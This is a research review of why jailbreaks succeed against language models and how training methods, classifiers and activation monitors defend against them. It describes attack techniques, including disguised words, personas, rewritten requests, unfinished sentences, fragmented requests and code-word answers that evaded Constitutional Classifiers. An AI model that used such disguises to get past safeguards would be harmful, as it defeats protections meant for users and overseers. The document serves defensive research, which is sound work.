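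This attack therefore involved two failures. At first, the model represented the parts of the request but not the harmful request they formed together. Later, the form of its own sentence made it less likely to refuse, much as opening with a phrase of agreement does.

The follow-up describes a second prompt that disguised the word differently, which the model refused. Tracing suggested that the refusal hardly depended on the word "make", although the researchers had expected the model to process the prompt like a weaker version of the successful jailbreak. To check, they changed the request to a harmless one about detecting a bomb. The model still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. It answered the harmless request normally when the word was disguised as in the successful jailbreak.

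The researchers also suppressed the features associated with saying "bomb" partway through the refusal. The model still refused, but it now declined to identify or detect particular people, which nobody had asked it to do. The model was apparently set to refuse before it had determined what to refuse.

The refusal of the failed jailbreak is not good evidence that the model detected the harm, just as Llama's blanket refusals of encoded requests were not. Anthropic speculates that the disguise resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training. The tracing couldn't confirm this because the identified features left much of the activity behind the refusal unexplained. The case also covers only a few prompts and one model.

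### Where each kind of attack succeeds

The disguised-word jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest case of a failure of representation, because the model answered before it had formed the idea that normally leads it to refuse. Code disguises may work the same way, since the harmfulness and refusal signals both stay near their levels for harmless prompts. To confirm this, researchers would need a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests in the same code format.

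Personas are the best evidence for a failure of readout, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal drops while the harmfulness signal stays high. The villainous persona that worked so well on Qwen 1.5 is further evidence, because it lowered the harmfulness signal only modestly. But personas lowered that signal considerably in Vicuna 13B, so they may not work this way in every model.

Rewriting is harder to classify because the harmfulness signal in Llama 3.1 8B is low, which suggests a failure of representation, but the refusal signal is still high. The low harmfulness signal therefore can't be the only reason the model answers. The failure seems to come later, when a tendency to agree outweighs the refusal or when the model abandons a refusal it has already started. Rewriting may also make the request milder, so a lower harmfulness reading would be partly correct.

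Existing measurements can't locate the failure when a prompt buries a harmful request among harmless tasks. Some of these prompts end with a harmless task, such as writing a haiku, so activations at the end of the prompt may largely reflect that task, even if the model represented the harmful request correctly several lines earlier. Measuring activations at the end of the harmful request would help locate the failure.

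It is also unclear how machine-optimized strings affect what a model represents. Arditi and colleagues found that these strings suppress the refusal direction, but in Llama 2 7B the strings left the main refusal head fully active and increased the agreement head's activity. Both findings could be true, since many components contribute to the refusal direction and a string might suppress components other than the main refusal head. Neither finding shows whether the model still represents the request as harmful, because both concern refusal.

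## Whether further training closes the gap

If jailbreaks work because safety training covers too little, training on disguised requests should help, including against similar disguises. If a model instead represents harmful and harmless requests in some disguise alike, as in the worked example where both were at (−1, 3), it can't refuse more of the harmful ones without also refusing more of the harmless ones. A test therefore has to measure both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests in the same disguise that the model refuses.

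Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in a certain disguise, and further training raises its refusal rate for the harmful ones to 95%. If it still refuses only about 10% of the harmless ones, it can tell the two kinds apart. If it now refuses 94% of them, the cause is uncertain. The model's representation may not separate the two kinds, or the training may have included only harmful requests in that disguise, so that refusing everything in that disguise was the easiest rule to learn. Over-refusal is good evidence of a flawed representation only if the training also included harmless requests in the disguise and the model still couldn't learn the difference.

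Few studies report both figures, which limits what their results can settle.

### Training on unfinished sentences

Models are more likely to answer a harmful question when the prompt continues into the first words of an answer. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, wrote 210 harmful questions both as finished questions and as unfinished sentences. The unfinished ones used nine kinds of ending, such as words that introduce a method, an example or a numbered list. Across several open-weight models, the finished questions drew harmful replies 26% of the time and the unfinished ones 38%, counting any reply that the judge scored above zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rates were 14% and 25%. When the models refused an unfinished prompt, they usually completed the sentence first.

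The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each paired with an immediate refusal. The prompts ended in a bare comma, words introducing an example, or words introducing a method. Afterward the model resisted the method endings much better, but its resistance to the other two hardly changed, even though the training included them. Among the kinds of ending left out of training, resistance clearly improved only for the numbered list, and for the rest it changed little or got worse. Similar training on Qwen3 4B raised the attack success rate and degraded the model's writing.

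The poor spread to other endings fits the view that safety training generalizes narrowly. Numbered lists are arguably the most similar to the method endings, since both begin a procedure, though both kinds had also been among the most effective and so had the most room to improve. But the same view predicts that training on an ending should fix it, and for two of the three it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, using certain words as a cue for refusing. This would work for words that introduce a method, which are distinctive, but not for words that introduce an example, which are common in harmless text.

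Another result suggests competing objectives. The model was trained only on unfinished prompts, yet it improved more on finished questions. This could happen even if what it learned generalized perfectly, because the tendency to complete an unfinished sentence could outweigh most of that learning, as in the earlier calculation about an opening phrase of agreement.

The format of the prompts may also have weakened the result. The training examples labelled the instruction and the response, but the main tests seem to have used bare text. In Llama, adding the usual chat markers nearly closed the gap between finished and unfinished prompts. It gave harmful replies to finished prompts 33% of the time and to unfinished ones 58% of the time as bare text, compared with 17% and 18% with the markers. In Qwen3 4B, a large gap remained even with the markers (42% and 66%).

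Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the tuned models refused harmless unfinished sentences, so the experiment can't show whether the models represent harmful and harmless ones alike. Another of their experiments offers better evidence. They identified neurons, single units within a layer, that seemed to keep a sentence going, and reduced their activity to a quarter. The model then refused more of the harmful prompts in XSTest and answered nearly as many of the harmless ones as before. This suggests that the model could already tell harmful from harmless, at least for these plainly worded prompts, but a tendency to continue was interfering with its refusals.

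### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of consistency training, the remedy that Angell is working on. In the first, the model replies to the plain request, ideally with a refusal, and then learns to give the same reply to the disguised one. In the second, training makes the model's activations for the disguised prompt, $h(\tilde x)$, match those that the original model had for the plain prompt, $h_0(x)$, by reducing

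$$\lVert h(\tilde x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first version protected better against jailbreaks. The second version corrects representations directly, but only at the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, so its weaker result does not rule out the view that representations are at fault. The model can still draw on the disguise's tokens while it writes its reply, and if the disguise adds text at the end of the prompt, there may be only one shared token to correct.

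Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, developed the first version further. Angell was one of the project's two supervisors. Their method starts with two copies of a model. The student reads the disguised prompt $\tilde x$ and writes a reply. The teacher, which never changes, reads the plain request $x$ and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. The penalty at token $t$ is

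$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far.

Suppose the student, given the disguised request, assigns a probability of 60% to starting with agreement and 40% to starting with an apology. The teacher, given the plain request, assigns them 1% and 99%. The penalty is then log(60), or about 4.1, for agreement and about −0.9 for the apology, so training shifts the student toward apologizing. Nobody has to write an example refusal or label the request as harmful. But the teacher must already refuse the plain request, because the method can only teach the student what the teacher already does.

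The teacher's probabilities also depend on what the student has already written. If the teacher's refusals are shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, the teacher would probably continue an answer that had opened with agreement, and the penalty would shrink after the first few tokens. The training may therefore mainly change how replies begin.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 disguised harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks. The other used an adaptive attacker, a language model rewarded for drawing out harmful answers. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, and scored it on 83 others, with up to 40 attempts at each. The table shows attack success rates. "Imitation" is the older method, in which the student copies replies prepared in advance.

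| Model | Fixed attacks: untrained | Imitation | New method | Adaptive attacker: untrained | Imitation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for imitation against the adaptive attacker, 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models, but the advantage of the new method is clear either way.)

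The models were tested on new requests but a familiar type of attack. All the fixed attacks, in training and in testing, put the request into a role-play or invented scenario, and none used ciphers or machine-optimized strings. The adaptive attacker could have tried something else, but in every round it was given three examples of successful jailbreaks, drawn at first from the same role-play collection. So the experiment shows that 100 examples can protect a model against new requests and new wordings within one type of attack, but it doesn't test whether the protection extends to other types.

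It also doesn't show what the models learned. Every training request was harmful, so a model that refused all role-play, as Claude v1.3 seemed to, would have scored perfectly. Han and colleagues mention that imitation made gpt-oss-20b refuse far too much, but they give no over-refusal rate for any model trained against jailbreaks. They did measure over-refusal when they used the method to teach models to mention safety hazards. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81, while two other models' scores stayed level or improved.

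The training also weakened other abilities, despite the paper's title. The new method lowered the three models' scores on a test of following precise instructions by 8 to 16 points, and Qwen3 8B fell from 81% to 59% on a mathematics test. Imitation did much more damage to gpt-oss-20b, whose mathematics score fell from 91% to 7%. That model's perfect record against the adaptive attacker is weak evidence of safety, since a model this damaged may be unable to give a usable answer to anything.

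Consistency training could easily supply the missing half of the test by including harmless requests. The teacher model would receive a plain harmless request, and the student model would receive the same request inside a role-play and learn to answer it as the teacher does. If one student learned to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, and did the same with new requests, its representations of the two kinds would have to be separable.

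### Reasoning before refusing

Wang and colleagues found that their models trained on direct refusals did poorly against jailbreaks. They then used the same sort of plain harmful requests but paired them with written reasoning that ends in a refusal, a method they call Safety Reasoning with Guidelines.

The researchers produced the examples by giving GPT-4o a harmful request along with guidelines for answering it. GPT-4o was to reason in steps, reflect on its reasoning, score how safe that reasoning was from 0 to 1, and base its final reply on the score. They used classifiers to keep only the responses that followed the guidelines and refused. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts so that the trained model would learn to reason this way without them. The user sees only the final reply.

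The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with the small and large training sets described earlier.

| Attack | Direct refusals, small set | Direct refusals, large set | Reasoning, small set | Reasoning, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Cipher-style prompt | 50% | 58% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 66% | 50% | 19% | 17% |
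| Persuasion | 84% | 92% | 72% | 44% |

With direct refusals, the larger set made the model more vulnerable to three of the four jailbreaks. More examples of undisguised requests don't cover disguised ones. The larger set also had six ordinary requests for every harmful one instead of three, which may have made the model more likely to answer. With reasoning, the larger set didn't make the model more vulnerable to any of the jailbreaks.

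Neither kind of training included any jailbreaks, so the difference can't come from covering more disguises. Wang and colleagues think that reasoning draws out knowledge the model already has. Reasoning might also help because the model restates a disguised request in its own plain words, making it more like the requests it trained on. Either way, a model can learn to resist some disguises without seeing examples of them.

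Some guidelines mattered more than others. In a test with the small set, training on step-by-step reasoning alone cut the cipher's success rate from 50% to 2.5% but left role-play's almost unchanged at 30%. Adding reflection and a safety score lowered role-play's rate to 11%, and telling the model to act on the score lowered it to 4.5%. One model that had learned to score its reasoning but not to act on the score gave itself a 0, the lowest possible, and then wrote the harmful answer. It recognized the harm without acting on it, although here the recognition appeared in written text and not only in the model's activations. Defending against the ciphers may have required only extra reasoning, while defending against role-play may also have required training the model to act on its judgment.

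Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that rewrite the request. These succeeded 68% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 96% of the time against the one trained on direct refusals. Most of the successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers put a guideline about roles before each request. This lowered the reasoning model's rate from 68% to 14% but didn't help the other model. Because they wrote the guideline after examining the attacks, the drop is weaker evidence of resistance to unseen attacks than the results in the table.

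The evidence is again weakest on harmless requests. The reasoning models did slightly better than the others on coding, mathematics and tool use, but none of those tests includes harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. A model that had learned to treat any story or appeal to good purposes as a sign of a jailbreak would do just as well on them. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), which derives the guidelines from a model's observed errors instead of taking them from researchers, mentions that tests of jailbreak defenses need to check for over-refusal.

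Training in moral reasoning has left a similar gap for role-play. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested AI agents against five kinds of persona attack. In 27-billion-parameter models, the training reduced the average harm done by the attacks from 0.162 to 0.031 on the study's scale. The trained models resisted four of the attacks almost completely, but fictional framing still worked about as well as before, at around 0.2. The training also lowered accuracy on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, from 78% to 66.5%. The models may have started to condemn harmless acts, which would resemble over-refusal, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they made that kind of error.

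### Training aimed at representations

Some researchers have tried to correct a model's activations directly. The usual reason, given in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), is that ordinary fine-tuning and training against known attacks often fail on attacks the model hasn't seen.

Two methods from 2024 set the pattern. Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations become scrambled when it starts to produce harmful content, which leaves it unable to continue. Latent adversarial training adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the activations $h$, chosen to make the model misbehave as badly as possible, and trains the model to behave well anyway:

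$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_\theta(h+\delta).$$

Here $L_\theta$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ behaves, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Later evaluations found that such methods stop many attacks that weren't used in training, but that they can make models less useful and that attackers who adapt to them often still succeed.

Wang and colleagues found that circuit breakers and latent adversarial training blocked persuasion better than reasoning from guidelines did. They started with Meta's safety-trained Llama 3 8B, which already resisted role-play and ciphers well. Persuasion worked on it 32% of the time. Reasoning from guidelines lowered that to 26%, circuit breakers to 4% and latent adversarial training to 2%.

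Such results may support the view that representations are flawed, but latent adversarial training also widens the coverage of safety training. A jailbreak shifts the model's activations away from those of the plain request. Training on every small shift covers many disguised versions of the request without anyone having to write them. The method could succeed by repairing the representation, or by teaching the rest of the model to refuse over a wider region of the same representation.

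*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) applies a related method to the model's reply. It trains on the model's activations as the model writes, so that the model continues to detect harmful content, and teaches it to give a relevant safe answer instead of a flat refusal. The paper reports attack success rates up to a hundred times lower than under the best earlier defense, across six kinds of attack. The training may strengthen a representation that models already have, since Chua and colleagues found that models represent harm in their own answers.

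Translation offers a natural test because it changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little text online, and researchers disagree about why. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes the problem to the model's representations, which separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in those languages than in English. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues blame safety training that concentrates on the major languages, even though the model's understanding is largely shared across languages. They found middle layers where activations depend mostly on meaning rather than language, and they propose aligning models at those layers.

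Both diagnoses could be right about different layers. A model might represent the two versions of a request similarly in its middle layers and still fail to separate harmful from harmless requests in the layers that determine whether it refuses. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) added a training goal that makes the activations for different languages point in the same direction, and this raised safety in all the languages tested to about the level of English. This resembles consistency training, with translation as the disguise. The result shows that training can close the gap, but it doesn't favor either diagnosis because both predict it.

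### Moral categories in 23 models

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of the two kinds of training. It starts from prototype theory, a psychological theory that people categorize a new case by how closely it resembles a category's central examples. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. On this account, moral categories work similarly. Beating a dog is a more typical case of cruelty than forgetting to feed it once, and someone who knows the typical cases can recognize cruelty under an unfamiliar description.

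Li and colleagues looked for this structure in 23 language models. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve how typical each case was within its category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problem, which suggests that neither scale nor the usual post-training removes it. Reblitz-Richardson found that directions for moral content form early in pretraining. The two findings are compatible because those directions separate moral text from neutral text, which a model could do well while still confusing one moral category with another.

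The researchers then trained models on 251,334 human moral judgments in two ways. Behavioral training taught the models to give the same judgments in their replies. Representational similarity optimization adjusted the models' activations so that their arrangement matched the categories in the human judgments, without optimizing the replies. In the dog example, the second method would bring the beating close to the center of cruelty and leave the missed meal nearer the edge.

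Behavioral training taught the models to give the intended judgments, but it left the arrangement of moral categories largely unchanged and made the models more vulnerable to attack. Representational training improved the stated judgments less, but it consistently made models of different sizes more resistant across several benchmarks and kinds of attack.

Because both methods used the same judgments, the difference can't come from the range of cases they covered. This is stronger evidence that representations matter than any correlation between models, but it has limited force against the safety-training view. The behavioral training taught moral judgment, not refusal of disguised harmful requests, so its failure doesn't show what adding examples of such refusals would do. The successful method was also a form of training, so training can address the flaw, if it is one.

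Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 made little use of moral content. If the same were true of the models that Li and colleagues trained, rearranging that content should hardly have affected jailbreaks. Either those models base refusal on more of what they represent, as Llama 3.1 8B seemed to, or the training also strengthened the link between what they represent and what they refuse. Better-separated categories could also lead a model to classify more requests as harmful, so the improvement would be most meaningful in models that still answered harmless requests in the same disguises.

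### What a gain in resistance can reveal

The aim of a training method doesn't reliably predict which part of the model it changes. Wang and colleagues trained a model to reason using only text, but this also changed its activations. After training on direct refusals, the activations for jailbreaks were still mixed in with those for ordinary requests. After training on reasoning, almost all the attacks were clearly separate, much as with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Li and colleagues' behavioral training was also ordinary fine-tuning on text, but it left the structure they measured mostly unchanged.

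The separation that Wang and colleagues found also doesn't show that the model had learned to recognize disguised harm. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary, undisguised requests, so the disguise alone might explain why the activations differed.

Copying activations between models could help locate the change that further training makes. Researchers could record the trained model's activations for a disguised request at a middle layer, then feed them through the later layers of the version from before that training. If the earlier version then refused, the training must have improved what the early layers pass on. If it still answered, the important change was probably in the later layers. Irpan and colleagues ran a similar test, without any training, on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. They replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations for a prompt containing the opinion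 with those for the same question without it. Doing this at every layer raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the opinion from 49% to 86%, though this is nearly the same as showing the model the plain question. Doing it at one layer raised the share to 65%, so part of the fault lay in what that layer passed on and part elsewhere.

Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, would still be the most direct test of whether a model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. HARC comes closest to this test, because in the smaller models it reduced both successful attacks and refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest. But those requests only sounded dangerous, and none of them used the personas, rewriting or code that the attacks did.

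## What each view implies for building safeguards

A developer who thinks safety training covers too little will train on more kinds of prompt. The extra examples should include harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones, so that the model doesn't just learn to refuse every disguised request. Wei and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because attackers can combine simple techniques in too many ways for training to cover.

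More data also wouldn't remove the conflict between objectives, so one suggestion is that developers might have to build human values into pretraining. If pretraining text contained more examples of people who agree to something and then stop themselves, a model that began its response by agreeing would be more likely to refuse afterward.

### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues mainly advised safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may struggle with disguised text too. A more capable model might even hide a message inside ordinary-looking prose, with no sign that a weaker filter could detect.

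Attackers can also use a model's own abilities against it. When Wei and colleagues asked models to invent disguises for requests, Claude came up with Base64, and GPT-4 chose Spanish with numerals in place of some letters. Because nobody can list in advance every code a new model will understand, Wei and colleagues concluded that future models will probably need safeguards about as sophisticated as the models themselves.

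Parity can mean that the model itself must be as good at refusing as it is at answering, or that some other system must be able to understand whatever the model can. A separate classifier meets only the second requirement.

### The argument for a separate classifier

Angell and colleagues recommended such classifiers in the June 2025 version of their paper. Their first reason comes from the distillation experiments. An attacker can train an open model on a closed model's harmless replies, search for jailbreaks on the copy, and then use them on the original. Angell and colleagues argue that strengthening the safeguards inside the original can't prevent this. A classifier is harder to copy this way because it gives no replies to imitate, though an attacker can still learn something from what it blocks or allows.

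Developers had other reasons to use separate classifiers. A classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so it avoids the conflict between helping and refusing. It can check a finished answer, which is often easier than producing a safe one. Developers can also audit, adjust and replace a classifier without retraining the main model.

Only the first of these reasons depends much on the claim that representations are flawed. Avoiding a conflict of objectives addresses one of the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed, and a safeguard that can be replaced quickly is useful whatever makes jailbreaks work.

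The claim about representations may even weaken the case for the recommendation. If models with similar representations share weaknesses, a classifier built from a model similar to the one it guards should share that model's weaknesses. Developers often build classifiers from their own smaller models, and Angell and colleagues found that models from the same family were usually the most alike.

How much this matters depends on how often the two systems fail on the same prompt. If the model lets through a share $p_1$ of attacks and the classifier a share $p_2$, the share that gets past both is

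$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10% and the failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 6.4%, so most of the expected benefit is gone.

Defenders of classifiers can reply that a classifier reads the answer as well as the prompt, and that developers can build it from a different family of models. Anthropic's classifiers offer some evidence on the first point. They offer none on using a different family, because Anthropic built them from Claude models to guard other Claude models.

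### Constitutional Classifiers

The method begins with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of permitting content that explains high-school chemistry but restricting content about purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translate and paraphrase them, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. Another program generates more attacks.

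One classifier learns from these examples to judge prompts. A second scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through. The method therefore follows the advice to broaden safety data, but uses the data to train a classifier separate from the language model.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their classifier. To test the first, they invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The first version also refused far more harmless requests than later ones.

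The second version covered chemical weapons and was much more practical. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. However, this version, with its small increase in refusals, was not the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking.

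Attackers later found two weaknesses. They could scatter a request in fragments through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that made no sense without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute needed by having a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges.

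The final system first screens traffic with a probe on the guarded model's own activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then uses both scores together to determine whether to block. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

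| System | Computation, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The gain in protection is less certain, because the guarded models differed and the rates come from very few vulnerabilities: 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first system, two in 226,000 on the second and one in 198,000 on the last. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

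Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new design. The 0.05% is also an average over exchanges that mostly have nothing to do with weapons. Chemists and biologists probably see more refusals, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

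In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. AISI's automated technique also worked against the best-defended systems.

These results suggest that a safeguard can be somewhat weaker than the model it protects. The Haiku 4.5 classifier guarded the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A disguise works only if the larger model understands it and the smaller one misses it, and such disguises can make the larger model less useful. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragments with coded answers. The difference between those two scores is a warning that attackers can probably find disguises that impair the model less.

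### Whether the classifier has the same blind spots

If the flaw is in how a model represents disguised prompts, a classifier that reads only the answer should help, because it never processes the jailbreak and so the jailbreak can't directly distort its representation. Chua and colleagues also found that models represent harm in their own answers even when they represented the prompt as harmless, which supports this approach.

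But a classifier that receives only the answer can't interpret code words defined in the prompt. The exchange classifier can, because it also receives the prompt, but this exposes it to the jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found fewer vulnerabilities with the exchange classifier, which suggests that the missing context mattered more in practice than exposure to the jailbreak. This evidence is weak because only two attacks succeeded against the exchange classifier.

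Some classifiers inherit weaknesses from the chat models they come from. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes two that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Their training as assistants probably overrode their later training as classifiers, which would be a conflict of objectives inside the safeguard. A classifier that outputs only a score can't fail this way because it can't write an answer.

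Switching to another developer's model may leave some of the same errors in place. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have already measured correlated errors across vendors' models. If models are converging on similar representations, as the platonic representation hypothesis proposes, switching developers will offer less and less protection.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B and attacked each in turn with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes on Vicuna's activations, and filters for strange text. The six safeguards other than the guard model tended to fail on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.585 between pairs.

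Two safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, the successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. To show that two safeguards share a flaw, researchers would have to find a higher correlation than this, and Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't find any pair that clearly had one.

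Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, a probe in Vicuna's middle layers blocked 30, and a probe in its early layers blocked none. The middle-layer probe had separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well (AUROC 0.93), but the attacks moved its scores into the harmless range. A different attack method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first method.

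Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model did not measurably reduce successful attacks. All seven together let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. They also refused 83% of harmless requests on the same topics, while the guard model alone refused 26% and Vicuna with no safeguards refused 8%. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% estimated from testing them one by one. Vicuna is an old model with weak safety training, so these figures are limited evidence about commercial products, but they show why developers need to test the whole combination.

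A comparison by Cunningham and colleagues bears more directly on lineage. Two external classifiers made more similar errors than their probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier did, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. The probe depends entirely on the guarded model's representations, so the safeguard most closely tied to that model added the most. The type of input a safeguard uses may therefore matter as much as its lineage.

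None of these studies isolates the effect of lineage. To do that, researchers could train two classifiers on identical examples, one from the guarded model's family and one from another family of equal ability. They would then search for jailbreaks using only the guarded model and compare how many each classifier missed. If flawed representations cause jailbreaks, the classifier from the same family should miss more, even after controlling for the difficulty of each request.

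### Latent Guard

If a model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway, a monitor could detect the harmfulness from the model's activations and block the answer. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, based on their finding that activations at the end of the instruction reflect harmfulness more than refusal. Latent Guard needs almost no extra computation because the model already computes those activations.

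Latent Guard averages the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless training prompts at every layer. For a new prompt $x$, it then computes

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{+})-\cos(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{-})\right].$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the prompt's activations after layer $\ell$ (layer 0 is the input to the first layer), $\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the harmful average, $\mu_\ell^{-}$ is the harmless average, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The monitor flags the prompt if $s(x)$ is zero or more.

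With two numbers per layer, the harmful average at one layer might point along (0, 1) and the harmless average along (1, 0). A prompt at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful average and 0.6 to the harmless one, so this layer contributes the difference, 0.2. If the only other layer contributes −0.1, the average across the two layers is 0.05, and Latent Guard flags the prompt.

### The October 2026 test

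Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard and similar monitors on 15 open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Ai2. They compared 38 "readers", each of which combined a scoring method with a training set and was applied either at the end of the instruction or just before the reply.

The test used 2,248 prompts, reworded to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. The 1,712 harmful prompts included slang and misspellings, persuasive arguments, and jailbreak-style stories. Of the 536 harmless prompts, 300 had the same kind of jailbreak framing and 236 contained violent-sounding words. Most tests of jailbreak defenses lack harmless prompts disguised in these ways.

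On familiar kinds of prompt, every activation monitor was almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, the original Latent Guard had a median AUROC of only 0.62, and the word-frequency classifier beat it in every model. The original Latent Guard was trained on only 100 examples of each kind, but training it on 2,000 of each, as many as the word classifier had, hardly helped.

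The researchers also compared each monitor with the model's own refusals. A model typically refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
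|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the instruction, 2,000 examples of each kind | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier, 2,000 examples of each kind | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a separate classifier) | 39.5% |
| Jev (a hosted commercial classifier) | 66.8% |

Moving Latent Guard to the token just before the reply nearly doubled what it caught. It caught more than refusal in 12 models and did clearly worse in none, although the median gain within a model was 7 points, less than the table suggests. But the activations at that token mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and a direction built to measure refusal did just as well. Mishra and colleagues also trained a linear probe there on examples labelled by harm, and it lost its advantage as the number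 of examples grew. It caught 8 points more than refusal with 100 examples of each kind, but 2.5 points less with 2,000.

Although the monitor measures refusal, it can detect harmful prompts better than refusal does because it gives a score instead of a yes or no. It flagged about 94% of the harmful prompts that the models had refused and 18% of those they had apparently answered. Many of those apparent answers weren't full answers, because the researchers had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a separate sample of 135 replies with no such phrases, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial, watered-down or differently worded refusals. The monitor also flagged some prompts that the models had fully answered, including one that produced a fake news report of an earthquake, so near-refusals don't explain all of its advantage over refusal.

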